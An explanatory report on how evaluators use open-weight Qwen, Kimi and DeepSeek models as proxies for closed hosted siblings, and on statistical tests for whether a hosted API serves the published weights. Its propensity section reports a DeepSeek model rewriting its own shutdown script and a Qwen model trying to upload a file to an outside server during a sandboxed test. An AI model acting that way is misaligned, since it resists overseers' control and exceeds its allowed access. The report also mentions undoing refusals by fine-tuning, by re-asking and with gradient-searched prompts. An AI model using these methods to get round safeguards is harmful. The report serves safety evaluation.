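# Using open-weight Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek models to judge the same developers' closed models

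## Why testers use open models to judge closed ones

On 16 November 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, the new flagship of its Qwen language models. Customers can use it through Alibaba's cloud service and apps, but the company is withholding the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). The previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, came out in August with weights that anyone can download. Outside evaluators who want to know how well Qwen4-Max can break into a computer network, or how readily it misleads people, can send it questions through Alibaba's service. They can also run Qwen3.8-Max on private machines, test it much more thoroughly, and use the results to draw conclusions about Qwen4-Max.

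Testers who take the second course use the older model as a proxy. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Users reach a hosted model by sending requests to a service, and a hosted model is closed if its developer has not published the weights. An open-weight model and a hosted model from the same developer form a sibling pair.

Such pairs may become more common. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that usually publishes its flagships, issued a risk policy on 3 December 2026. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that under this policy, approving a model for the company's online service does not approve it for download, and that DeepSeek's most capable models could remain available only through that service. A day later, the Chinese news site 观察者网 noticed that the policy had gone from DeepSeek's website (*DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源*, 2026).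 Alibaba plans to open smaller Qwen4 models. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that it released one with 35 billion parameters on 4 December. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion.

### Weights, training and services

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The weights, also called parameters, are the fixed numbers in that computation, and a complete set of them is called a checkpoint.

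Developers produce a checkpoint in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text and picks up most of its knowledge. In post-training, the developer trains it further on worked examples, judgements of its answers and practice tasks, which shapes its skill at long tasks, its manner and its refusals. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, posted a model card (a technical description) with the Qwen3.8-Max weights. The card lists both stages, so a tester who downloads the weights gets a finished assistant.

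Both Max models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, whereas a conventional network uses all of them. A mixture of experts has many small sub-networks, the experts, and a learned router that sends each token to a few of them. In each layer of Qwen3.8-Max, the router picks ten of 512 experts for each token, and one further expert always runs. About 95 billion of the model's 2.4 trillion parameters, or 4%, are active for any one token. The number of active parameters largely determines how much computation a token takes, but the model still needs enough memory for all its parameters because the next token may go to different experts.

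A hosted model combines weights with a service layer that the host adds. This layer includes filters that block some requests or answers, standing instructions (the system prompt), tools such as web search, usage limits, and rules that route requests to different checkpoints. Users see only the combined output of the weights and this layer.

### What a tester can do with downloaded weights

Auditors describe access to an AI system by its depth. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and read outputs, which is what a service normally offers. White-box access adds the model's weights, its internal activity and the ability to train it further, and grey-box access lies between the two. Testers can use fixed question sets and hand-written attacks at any of these levels, but they need white-box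 access or an equivalent to fine-tune a model or study its internals closely.

The most obvious advantage of a downloaded model is that it stays the same. A host can replace the checkpoint behind a model's name or withdraw it, so a tester who repeats an experiment three months later may be testing a different model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists this stability among the benefits of open weights. A second laboratory can also run the same test on the same file.

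Testers who have the weights can also compute exact token probabilities. The probability that a model writes a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. If a model gives a certain dangerous instruction once in 10,000 attempts, a tester using a service would have to send the prompt about 10,000 times to expect to see it once. A tester with the weights can compute the probability of a specific wording directly, though each wording of the instruction needs its own calculation. This is harder with the downloadable Qwen3.8-Max because it always writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the tester has to average over many samples of reasoning.

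When a model declines a task or does it badly, it may lack the skill, or post-training may have taught it not to use the skill. To help tell which, a tester can fine-tune the downloaded model, which means training it a little further, on similar tasks and try again. Casper and colleagues recommend this for finding dormant capabilities, and AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. NVIDIA supports both full fine-tuning of Qwen3.8-Max and LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added parameters.

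Testers can also look inside an open model, recording the values that pass between its layers to try to trace a behaviour to the mechanism that produces it. They can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the output, and use them to search for prompts that make the model act against its training. With a model available only as a service, they would have to find such prompts by trial and error.

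Confidentiality matters most for tests on sensitive subjects such as pathogens or network attacks. The questions themselves can be hazardous, and they lose value as a test if they reach the developer. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the test cases can adjust a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. An evaluator who runs open weights privately sends nothing back to the developer. AISI avoided the developers' own services when it tested the open-weight GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and it planned to add Kimi K3, from the Beijing developer Moonshot AI, once its weights were public.

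Finally, a private copy runs without the host's filters. When a hosted model declines a request, the refusal may come from the weights or from a filter in front of them, and Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor with only black-box access cannot tell which. DeepSeek's policy requires its staff to run a comparable test on any model meant for download, with the service's guardrails removed, because the downloaded weights do not include them.

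There is still a serious case for testing the hosted service itself. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of access in AI auditing, argues that black-box results are faithful to how a system would behave in practice. That is true for the prompts an auditor sends, on the day they are sent. Outsiders also have no other way to test a closed model directly. Nobody outside Alibaba can fine-tune a private copy of Qwen4-Max or record its internal activity, so outside auditors can use these deeper methods only on a different model.

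### What running the weights costs

NVIDIA says that serving Qwen3.8-Max takes "data-center-scale" computing. The amount depends on numerical precision, the number of bits that store each parameter. vLLM's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*, a guide from the makers of a widely used program for running models, gives these requirements for two types of NVIDIA processor:

| Precision | Size of the weights | B300 processors | H200 processors |
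|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4.45 TiB | 24 | 48 |
| 8-bit | 2.27 TiB | 16 | 32 |
| 4-bit | 1.32 TiB | 8 | 16 |

Few academic groups own even the eight processors in the bottom row, but ten million tokens of output from Qwen4-Max cost $45 at Alibaba's list price.

Storing each parameter in fewer bits (quantisation) reduces the hardware a model needs but alters the model slightly. NVIDIA (2026) compared its 4-bit version with the 16-bit original on six benchmarks and found differences of less than two points, some in each direction. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the 4-bit version scored 40.55 and the original 41.43. These differences are small enough for most work on capabilities. The comparison did not cover refusals or deception, so a tester who cares about those should check them separately.

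A tester can also rent the model from an independent host such as Fireworks AI or DeepInfra. The host still sees the questions, but Alibaba doesn't, and the tester gives up much of the control that made downloading the model attractive.

A tester who self-hosts a model is also responsible for getting its best performance. vLLM (2026) had to raise the model's reasoning budget, the number of tokens allowed for working through a problem, to reproduce its own evaluation results. AISI made no special effort to tune the open models it tested and thought its results probably understated their performance slightly.

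### Three claims about the closed model

A tester with results from the proxy may want to say that the closed model is the same model, is at least as capable, or will get a particular score.

If the open and closed models are the same, everything testers learn from the weights also applies to the closed model, except where the service layer changes its behaviour. Qwen3.8-Max is a favourable case, because Alibaba describes the hosted version as "based on" the downloadable weights. But the hosted version accepts images and can answer without reasoning first, while the download handles only text and, according to vLLM, contains no vision parameters. The hosted version must therefore include something extra, and "based on" doesn't establish whether the parameters that handle text are identical. Testers have to compare the two versions' outputs statistically to find out.

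Qwen4-Max is a different model from Qwen3.8-Max, although the two share a brand and a headline size of 2.4 trillion parameters. Deutscher (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*, reports that the new model activates 71 billion parameters at a time, down from 95 billion. It also has 328 billion additional parameters that act as a kind of cache, and a new attention mechanism (the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones).

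Assuming the closed model is at least as capable as the open one, as claimed, tests of the open model give a lower bound on what the closed model can do. If the open model can carry out an attack, the closed one presumably can too, but the closed model may also succeed at attacks that the open one fails to carry out.

There is decent evidence that Qwen4-Max is at least as good as the older open model at general skills. 박 (2026), in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, relays Alibaba's comparison of the two after pre-training alone. On knowledge, code, question answering and science, Qwen4-Max scored about 5 to 13% lower in bits per byte, a measure that is lower when a model predicts text better. But Stan reports that Alibaba also told customers it had removed training data aimed at boosting attack skills while keeping data for defensive work. The newer model could therefore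 be weaker at attack skills, where a safety tester would most like to know that it is at least as good. To find out, the tester needs to put at least some of the same questions about attack skills to both models.

Predicting a particular score is harder still. Qwen's model card compares Qwen3.8-Max with its predecessor, Qwen3.7-Max, on 31 benchmarks, and the newer model does better on all of them. On the benchmarks scored out of 100, the gains range from 0.2 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, to 35 points on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. A tester could not have predicted both scores by adding the same number of points to each of the older model's scores.

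Scores also depend on the test conditions. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, Alibaba reports 86.6 for Qwen3.8-Max and NVIDIA reports 76.03 for the 16-bit weights. Alibaba ran the model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with a five-hour limit, and the two companies allowed different output lengths. Their scores differ by more than ten points, nearly as much as the twelve-point difference between Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.7-Max in Alibaba's figures. Anyone forecasting a closed model's score has to hold the conditions fixed, estimate the difference between the models from questions given to both, and give a range.

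### Capabilities, propensities and safeguards

How far a result carries over also depends on whether the tester measured a capability, which is something a model can do when it tries, or a propensity, which is something it tends to do. DeepSeek's policy makes the same distinction. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports DeepSeek's reasoning that a model both able and inclined to deceive presents a different situation from one that is able but not inclined.

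An open model is a better guide to its closed sibling's capabilities than to its propensities, meaning how it tends to behave. Developers generally try to preserve and extend capabilities from one model to the next, but propensities depend heavily on post-training, and a developer can deliberately change them within a single generation. In October the AI company Cohere said that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight Qwen model, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. That is a good reason to run the same test on Qwen4-Max, but poor evidence of what the result would be, especially as Alibaba says it has added safety training since.

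Some of the safeguards that stop a model from doing harm it is capable of are refusals trained into the weights, which a tester can measure on a downloaded copy. These refusals may be weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Other safeguards exist only in the provider's hosted service. The safety organisation Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model that sometimes tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. ChinaTechNews gives the rate as 40% without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them. Someone testing only the downloaded weights would probably get a result near the higher figure, which is relevant to private copies but overstates the rate for the hosted service with its guardrails on.

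## Which open model corresponds to which closed one

Alibaba names its open models by size and its hosted models by tier. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion total parameters and 95 billion active ones, while "Max" in Qwen3.8-Max means only that it is the top model of the 3.8 generation. An evaluator judging a hosted model therefore has to work out which open model is closest to it and how the two differ.

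Alibaba's open models relate to their closed counterparts in four ways. The open model can be the checkpoint that the closed service launched with, an earlier version of the model the service runs now, a smaller model from the same generation, or a model of about the same size from the previous generation.

For most of the Max line's history, outsiders could download only the smaller Qwen models. Alibaba started the line in January 2025 but published no Max weights until August 2026, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch. For example, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max* (2025) announced a model with more than a trillion parameters that customers could use only through the company's service and chat app. Alibaba went back to withholding Max weights in November with Qwen4-Max. Qwen3.8-Max is the only earlier Max model with open weights, although Stan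 contrasts Qwen4-Max with "earlier Qwen flagships".

| Model | First offered | Parameters (total / active) | What the developer published or withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | February 2026 | 397B / 17B | Weights published as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 2026 | Undisclosed | No weights |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2026 | 27B / 27B | Weights published |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2026 | 35B / 3B | Weights published |
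| Qwen3.7-Max | 2026 | Undisclosed | No weights; architecture and training data undisclosed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 August 2026 | 2.4T / 95B | Text-only weights published as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B; training data undisclosed |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 27B / 27B | Weights published, with vision |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | 125B / 6B | Weights published |
| Qwen3.8-Max-0902 | 2 September 2026 | Not stated | No weights; only a general description of the changes |
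| Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | 2.4T / 71B | No weights |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 4 December 2026 | 35B / 3B | Weights published, with vision |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 2.8T / 104B | Weights published, with vision |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 2.8T / 104B | Weights published by 5 November |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 10 September 2026 | 552B / 8B for input, 16B for output | Weights published |

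### The same checkpoint with service features added

Qwen3.8-Max, as it stood at launch, has a closer open counterpart than any other Max model. Alibaba opened the service on 2 August and posted the weights within a week. According to Qwen's model card, the hosted model has image input, optional reasoning, built-in tools and a default context (the amount of text it can take in at once) of a million tokens. The downloadable model handles 262,144 tokens by default, and users can extend that to about a million.

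The lack of vision affects more than questions about pictures. Alibaba trained Qwen3.8-Max on text and images together, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the model uses its vision to check its own work. After building a web page, it can look at the rendered result and fix any problems. The downloaded model can write the same page but can't look at it, so it may do worse on a design task even if the parameters that handle text are identical.

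A fair comparison must use only what both versions support: text prompts, reasoning switched on at the same effort setting, fewer than 262,144 tokens and no built-in tools. It should also use the same sampling settings, which control how randomly the software picks each token. Qwen recommends a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 for the download. The download always reasons before answering, so anyone studying the hosted model's answers without reasoning has to test the service.

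It is unclear whether the benchmark scores in Qwen's card come from the download or the hosted model. The results column is headed Qwen3.8-Max, the hosted model's name, although the card belongs to the download. A separate list of evaluation results on the same page gives the download 43.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, the same figure as in the column. Qwen may have tested the download, or tested the hosted model and treated the two as interchangeable. The notes on test conditions don't settle the question, since the only context window they mention is 256K tokens, which suits either version.

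This is a problem for testers who want to check a private copy against Alibaba's figures. NVIDIA's run of the 16-bit weights scored 41.43 on the same exam, about two points lower. Different settings could explain the gap, but so could a difference between the hosted model and the download. The scores on two in-house benchmarks, for web projects and vector graphics, are the hardest to interpret because an automated judge grades the rendered images, and a model that could see its own drafts might have an advantage.

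Earlier in the year, Alibaba had similarly offered Qwen3.5-Plus, the hosted version of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which added built-in tools and a longer default context.

### A later snapshot of the same model

On 2 September, Alibaba added an updated snapshot of the hosted Qwen3.8-Max, called Qwen3.8-Max-0902, without releasing new weights (van Weelie, 2026, *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-Max-0902 for coding, agents and vision*). Alibaba says the snapshot is better at large software projects, coordinating several tools, and reading charts and documents, but gave no scores in the release note. The snapshot is most likely the August checkpoint with further post-training, in which case its size and architecture are unchanged.

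Customers can request this snapshot by its dated name. The plain name, qwen3.8-max, is less reliable for research because Alibaba can point it at a newer version. A tester who uses the plain name may be comparing the download with the August model or with a successor. It is safer to request a dated name and record the date of each test.

Moonshot's models give some idea of how much two versions of one model can differ. According to Kimi's launch post, K3.1 Pro is "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", made with substantially more computing power for post-training. Both models have 2.8 trillion parameters, and they were released about three months apart. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, K3 scored 55.95% and K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the score on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software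 flaws rose from 33.3% to 81%. An evaluator who used K3 as a proxy for K3.1 Pro would have been roughly right about its coding ability but would have greatly underestimated its hacking ability.

Moonshot treated K3.1 Pro as a new release and gave it a new version number. Qwen3.8-Max-0902 came only a month after the original, so it probably changed less. Still, the Kimi figures show that models with the same starting point and parameter count can perform differently on a dangerous skill. Testers can use the August download to predict how the September snapshot will perform, but they should check those predictions by giving the snapshot some of the same tasks.

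### A smaller model from the same generation

Before August 2026, evaluators who wanted an open model from the same generation as a closed Max model usually had to use a much smaller one. In the 3.6 generation, Alibaba kept Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.6-Plus closed and published the less capable Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, another article in The Batch. Qwen3.6-27B has less than 3% as many parameters as Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, if the Max model is at least as large as Qwen3-Max.

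A shared version number suggests two models share training data and methods, but outsiders cannot confirm this for Qwen3.7-Max or Qwen3.8-Max because Alibaba disclosed neither. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* calls Qwen3.8-27B a distilled descendant of the Max model, which would mean Alibaba trained it partly on the larger model's outputs. A distilled model might pick up some of the larger model's habits as well as its skills, which would make it a better proxy for that model's behaviour than its size suggests.

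The 3.8 generation is unusual because anyone can download both the large model and a small one. In August the testing company Artificial Analysis scored Qwen3.8-Max at 58 and Qwen3.8-27B at 52 on its Intelligence Index, an average of nine evaluations. Gaps on single skills can be much larger than this six-point difference, but researchers can run both models on the tasks they care about and measure how much the small model's results understate the large one's abilities.

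钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reported the day Qwen4-Max launched that Alibaba would release small and mid-sized open-weight Qwen4 models one after another, but so far it has released only Qwen4-35B-A3B. 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) reported that many developers had been hoping for a 27-billion-parameter model instead. Qwen4-Max has nearly 70 times as many parameters as Qwen4-35B-A3B and activates about 24 times as many per token.

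In other respects, Qwen4-35B-A3B is a convenient match for Qwen4-Max. TechNode reports that the open model takes text, images and video, has a context window of more than a million tokens, and lets users set how much it reasons or switch reasoning off. Qwen4-Max accepts the same kinds of input and has a context window of about the same length. So a tester can ask both models about a photograph, which is impossible with the text-only Qwen3.8 download.

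Published scores for these models can be misleading when they come from different months. Artificial Analysis gave Qwen4-35B-A3B 25 points on its index in December, five more than Qwen3.8-27B according to 智东西. But Qwen3.8-27B had 52 points in August. Its weights had not changed, so Artificial Analysis must have revised the index between August and December. Comparing the new model's 25 with the 58 that Qwen3.8-Max scored in August would therefore greatly exaggerate the gap between them.

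### A similar size from the previous generation

Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B is the open model closest in size to Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba launched three and a half months later. Alibaba's own results suggest that coding, at least, improved a good deal in that time. On DeepSWE 1.1, a software engineering test, Qwen reports 56.6 for the older model, and Stan relays a figure of 75.7 for the newer one. Alibaba may have run the test differently the second time, but a 19-point gap is too wide to attribute to that without evidence.

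Qwen4-Max also seems to use fewer tokens per task than Qwen3.8-Max. On Alibaba's internal Work360 test, the average cost of a task fell 62%, from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max, while list prices for input and output tokens fell only 25%. If the mix of tokens stayed the same, Qwen4-Max used about half as many per task. A token limit that is ample for Qwen4-Max could therefore cut Qwen3.8-Max off partway through a task, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the older model lacks a skill.

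Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is a third candidate. Its name places it in the older generation, but the programmer Simon Willison quotes Qwen calling it "an early preview of the architecture used in Qwen4". Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, that it has 125 billion parameters and activates six billion. Testers who suspect that some behaviour comes from the new architecture could look for it in this model.

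An evaluator can match Qwen4-Max to an open model by size, by generation or partly by architecture, but no open model matches it on all three. It isn't clear that size matters most. In Alibaba's published results, Qwen4-35B-A3B beat Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on six of twelve tests with less than a third of its parameters. For a skill such as hacking, where the evaluator mainly wants to know the most the closed model could do, the large older model seems the better choice because it is much stronger overall than the small ones. For refusals and manner, the small Qwen4 model may be closer if Alibaba gave both Qwen4 models similar safety training. If the budget allows, it makes sense to run both. If they behave alike, a guess about Qwen4-Max is somewhat safer, and if they differ, the difference is worth testing on Qwen4-Max directly.

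### Moonshot and DeepSeek

Moonshot and DeepSeek usually release the weights of their flagship models, so evaluators rarely need a substitute. The service around the model, special versions of it, and new models in the days before their weights come out remain closed.

At Moonshot, the time between a model's launch and the release of its weights has been short. According to hfviewer's *Kimi K3, previewed* (2026), Kimi K3 was announced on 16 July, with its weights due on 27 July. K3.1 Pro, the first model in the K3.1 series, went on sale on 23 October with a promise of weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release on 5 November.

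These intervals are a good time to test proxy methods. While a new model is still closed, evaluators can record predictions of how it will do, based on its open predecessor, and check them once the developer releases the weights. They can also save the hosted model's answers from the first days and compare them with the downloaded model's answers. Neither test is possible for Qwen4-Max unless Alibaba changes its mind and releases the weights.

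The Kimi downloads are also more complete than the large Qwen one. The *Kimi K3* model card lists a vision encoder, which converts images into a form the model can process, and a context of 1,048,576 tokens. Moonshot supplies the weights in a 4-bit format, so testers don't have to compress them and risk changing how the model behaves.

Two versions of K3.1 Pro are still not available to download. Moonshot sells one, K3.1 Pro Highspeed, through its service. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), it runs two to three times faster and costs twice as much for most tokens. A host can speed up a model by using better hardware or by altering the weights, so results from the standard download may not apply exactly to Highspeed. Moonshot trained the other version without removing material about cyberattacks. That version solved 90.5% of the tasks in the company's test of exploiting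 software flaws, compared with 81% for the released model. Outsiders cannot test it, and the download understates what Moonshot's methods can produce.

With DeepSeek, the main difficulty is knowing which model answers a request. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on 10 September, with its weights under the permissive MIT licence. The launch announcement (DeepSeek, 2026) said that the company was phasing out its larger model, V4-Pro, and that from 14 September every request for deepseek-v4-pro would go to V4.1-Flash until V4.1-Pro launched. Requests for the retired V4-Flash and its experimental vision version also went to V4.1-Flash. A tester who downloaded V4-Pro and compared it with the service of the same name in late September would therefore have tested two models with different architectures.

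DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and 智东西 reports that the assessment came out on 25 November. By then, DeepSeek had been sending requests for V4-Pro to another model for more than ten weeks. The assessment is still useful to people who run V4-Pro privately, if their copy is the version Concordia tested, but it is weaker evidence about the model DeepSeek's customers were using when it came out.

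### Why the supply of open siblings may change

Alibaba has commercial reasons to keep its best models closed. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* suggests that the company cares more about earning revenue from its top tier than about reaching as many users as possible. If it keeps publishing small models while selling the Max tier, the gap between its closed flagship and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B will widen with each generation, and evaluators will have to rely more on the small models.

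The Chinese government could also restrict releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against security. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents using open models would lead to a clampdown, because the state already watches domestic networks closely. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger, although the government allowed the release of DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3.

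DeepSeek's risk policy shows how a developer might decide which models to release openly. It assigns each new model one of three levels in each of four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model at the lowest level is weaker in that area than the best open-weight model, and DeepSeek can publish it after ordinary safety checks. At the middle level, where a model equals or beats the best open one, the company requires a further risk analysis, and 刘 reports that an internal ethics committee must approve the release of the weights. At the top level, where a model equals or beats the leading closed models, DeepSeek may publish the weights only if its analysis shows an adequate, documented safety margin, according to 观察者网.

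DeepSeek has taken the policy off its website, so it is unclear whether these rules are in force. If the company does follow them, it will tend to hold back the models with the most dangerous skills, and their open counterparts will be weaker in the areas that safety testers care about most. But the levels are relative, so a model that DeepSeek keeps closed today could qualify for release once competitors have published or sold something stronger.

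## Testing whether a hosted model is the published one

Results from downloaded weights apply most reliably to a hosted service when it runs the same checkpoint. Outsiders can check whether the hosted Qwen3.8-Max does by sending the same prompts to the service and to their own copy of the published weights, then comparing the outputs.

Token selection is partly random, so the same model will usually word an answer differently the second time, and comparing one output from the service with one from a trusted local copy is not enough. If the weights and settings match, each possible output has the same probability in both. The tester therefore has to compare two probability distributions, P for the local copy's outputs and Q for the service's. Statisticians call this a two-sample problem, because the tester sees only a sample from each distribution. The null hypothesis is that P = Q, and an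 identity test rejects it when the samples differ by more than chance would readily explain.

The false-alarm rate of such a test is how often it rejects when P and Q are the same, and testers usually set it at 5%. The test's power is how often it rejects when they differ, and it depends on the size of the difference and the number of samples.

### Model Equality Testing

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) put the problem in this form and compared several ways of solving it. The tester chooses a set of prompts and collects several completions of each from both models at the same temperature. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts at a time, each a 100-character fragment of Wikipedia in one of five languages with an instruction to continue the paragraph. In the main experiments, each model wrote an average of ten completions per prompt, or 250 in all, each limited to 50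 tokens.

The next step is to measure how far apart the two sets of completions are. There are so many possible 50-token texts that the same one may never turn up twice, so counting exact matches doesn't help much. Gao and colleagues instead counted the positions at which two completions have the same token. This count is their kernel, k, a measure of how similar two strings are. It goes into a formula called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

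MMD = mean k(p, p′) + mean k(q, q′) − 2 × mean k(p, q)

Here p and p′ are two completions of one prompt from the local copy, q and q′ are two from the service, and the last term pairs one from each. Suppose two local completions match at 12 positions on average, two service completions at 14, and mixed pairs at 10. The MMD is then 12 + 14 − 20 = 6. If the models were identical, mixed pairs would match as often as the others, and the MMD would be close to zero.

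The tester can use a permutation test to check whether 6 is larger than chance would produce. Software pools all the completions, randomly splits them into two new groups, and computes the MMD again. It repeats this many times to estimate which values to expect by chance. If the original value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester rejects P = Q.

In simulations, the test had a median power (detection rate) of 77.4% across altered versions of five open models. Some versions were compressed to fewer bits, and others had a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in their text. Results varied a lot between models. The test detected 4-bit compression of Llama-3.1 8B every time but 8-bit compression of the same model only 8% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate. For Gemma-2 9B, it detected 4-bit compression only 12% of the time.

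The test was much better at telling different models apart. Its power was 100% for every pair among 13 models except pairs within Meta's Llama family, where it was about 75% for the examples reported. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This suggests the test might detect when a service has moved to a later snapshot with more post-training.

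In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a Llama model offered by one of nine hosts. They compared each endpoint with Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision and flagged it only if it differed from both. They flagged 11, including all of Perplexity's endpoints. Measured by maximum mean discrepancy, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Each audit cost less than $1.

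An audit of Qwen3.8-Max would cost a little more, because both versions would have to reason before answering. If each answer took 2,000 tokens of reasoning, 250 answers would use half a million tokens, which would cost roughly $3 at Alibaba's list price. Running the local copy would be the larger expense.

### The Rank-Based Uniformity Test

A dishonest host could recognise a tester who sends the same Wikipedia fragment ten times, and answer those requests with the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each prompt only once, so the prompts can be ordinary user questions.

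For each prompt, the tester collects one response from the service and 100 from the local copy, then uses the local copy to score all 101. At each position in a response, the local copy ranks every token in the vocabulary from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the response's tokens, so a response with many unlikely tokens gets a high score.

The tester then works out where the service's response ranks among the local ones. If 71 of the 100 local responses have lower scores and none ties with it, its rank is 0.71. With ties, the formula is

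r = (number lower + U × number tied) / 100

where U is a random number between 0 and 1. If the service runs the same model with the same settings, its response is simply one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere in the order. Over many prompts, the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The table shows invented ranks for two services on five prompts, sorted from lowest to highest, next to the values a perfectly even spread would give.

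| Even spread | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far the ranks are from an even spread. The tester squares the difference between each rank and its even-spread value, adds up the squares, and adds 1/(12n), where n is the number of prompts. The result is 0.02 for Service A and 0.91 for Service B. With five prompts, the cut-off for a 5% false-alarm rate is about 0.45, so A passes. B fails because it keeps producing text that is unlikely under the local weights. A service that sampled less randomly than the local copy would also fail, but with too many low ranks.

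Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts per test. They simulated hosts that answer some fraction of requests with a substitute model, and averaged each test's power (its chance of detecting the substitution) over fractions from 0 to 1. Against 4-bit substitutes for three small models, the rank test averaged between 0.39 and 0.64, and the MMD test between 0.21 and 0.63. Against 8-bit substitutes, neither averaged above 0.16. Both tests more reliably detected hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety training, with the rank test averaging at least 0.86 and the MMD test at least 0.75.

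The rank test was also less sensitive to a minor formatting difference when Zhu and colleagues tried it on commercial hosts. The MMD test rejected one host's version of Mistral 7B in every trial, while the rank test rejected it in 19% of trials. The host had dropped the space at the start of each response, which shifted every later character by one position and disrupted the MMD test's position-by-position comparison. When the researchers restored the space, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

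For Qwen3.8-Max, the rank test requires little use of the hosted service but a lot of local computation. Testing 100 prompts takes 10,000 local responses. At 2,000 reasoning tokens each, that is 20 million tokens from a model that needs at least eight data-centre processors to run.

### DiFR and the shared seed

Both tests need many samples to average out the randomness in token selection. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of that randomness instead. Most modern serving software chooses a token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total. A number called the seed determines the noise. A tester who knows the seed can feed the service's finished response through a local copy of the published model, add the same noise, and check at each position whether the service's token has the highest total. If it doesn't, the tester records how far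 its total fell below the highest.

When the model and settings match, more than 98% of the tokens are identical. The rest differ because rounding varies with the hardware and with the other requests a processor is handling. This close agreement makes the method very sensitive. It separated 4-bit versions from the originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens, and within a few thousand it could detect 8-bit versions, which the rank test largely missed.

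An outside tester of Alibaba's service would have the weights but not the cooperation from the host that DiFR also requires. Alibaba would have to let the tester set the seed for each request and disclose exactly how its software turns the seed into noise and the noise into tokens. Activation-DiFR, a second method in the same paper, needs only a couple of tokens to detect 4-bit compression, but it requires even more from the host, which must record values from inside the model and send a compressed version of them with each response. A foreign company has little reason to do this for an evaluator it isn't working with.

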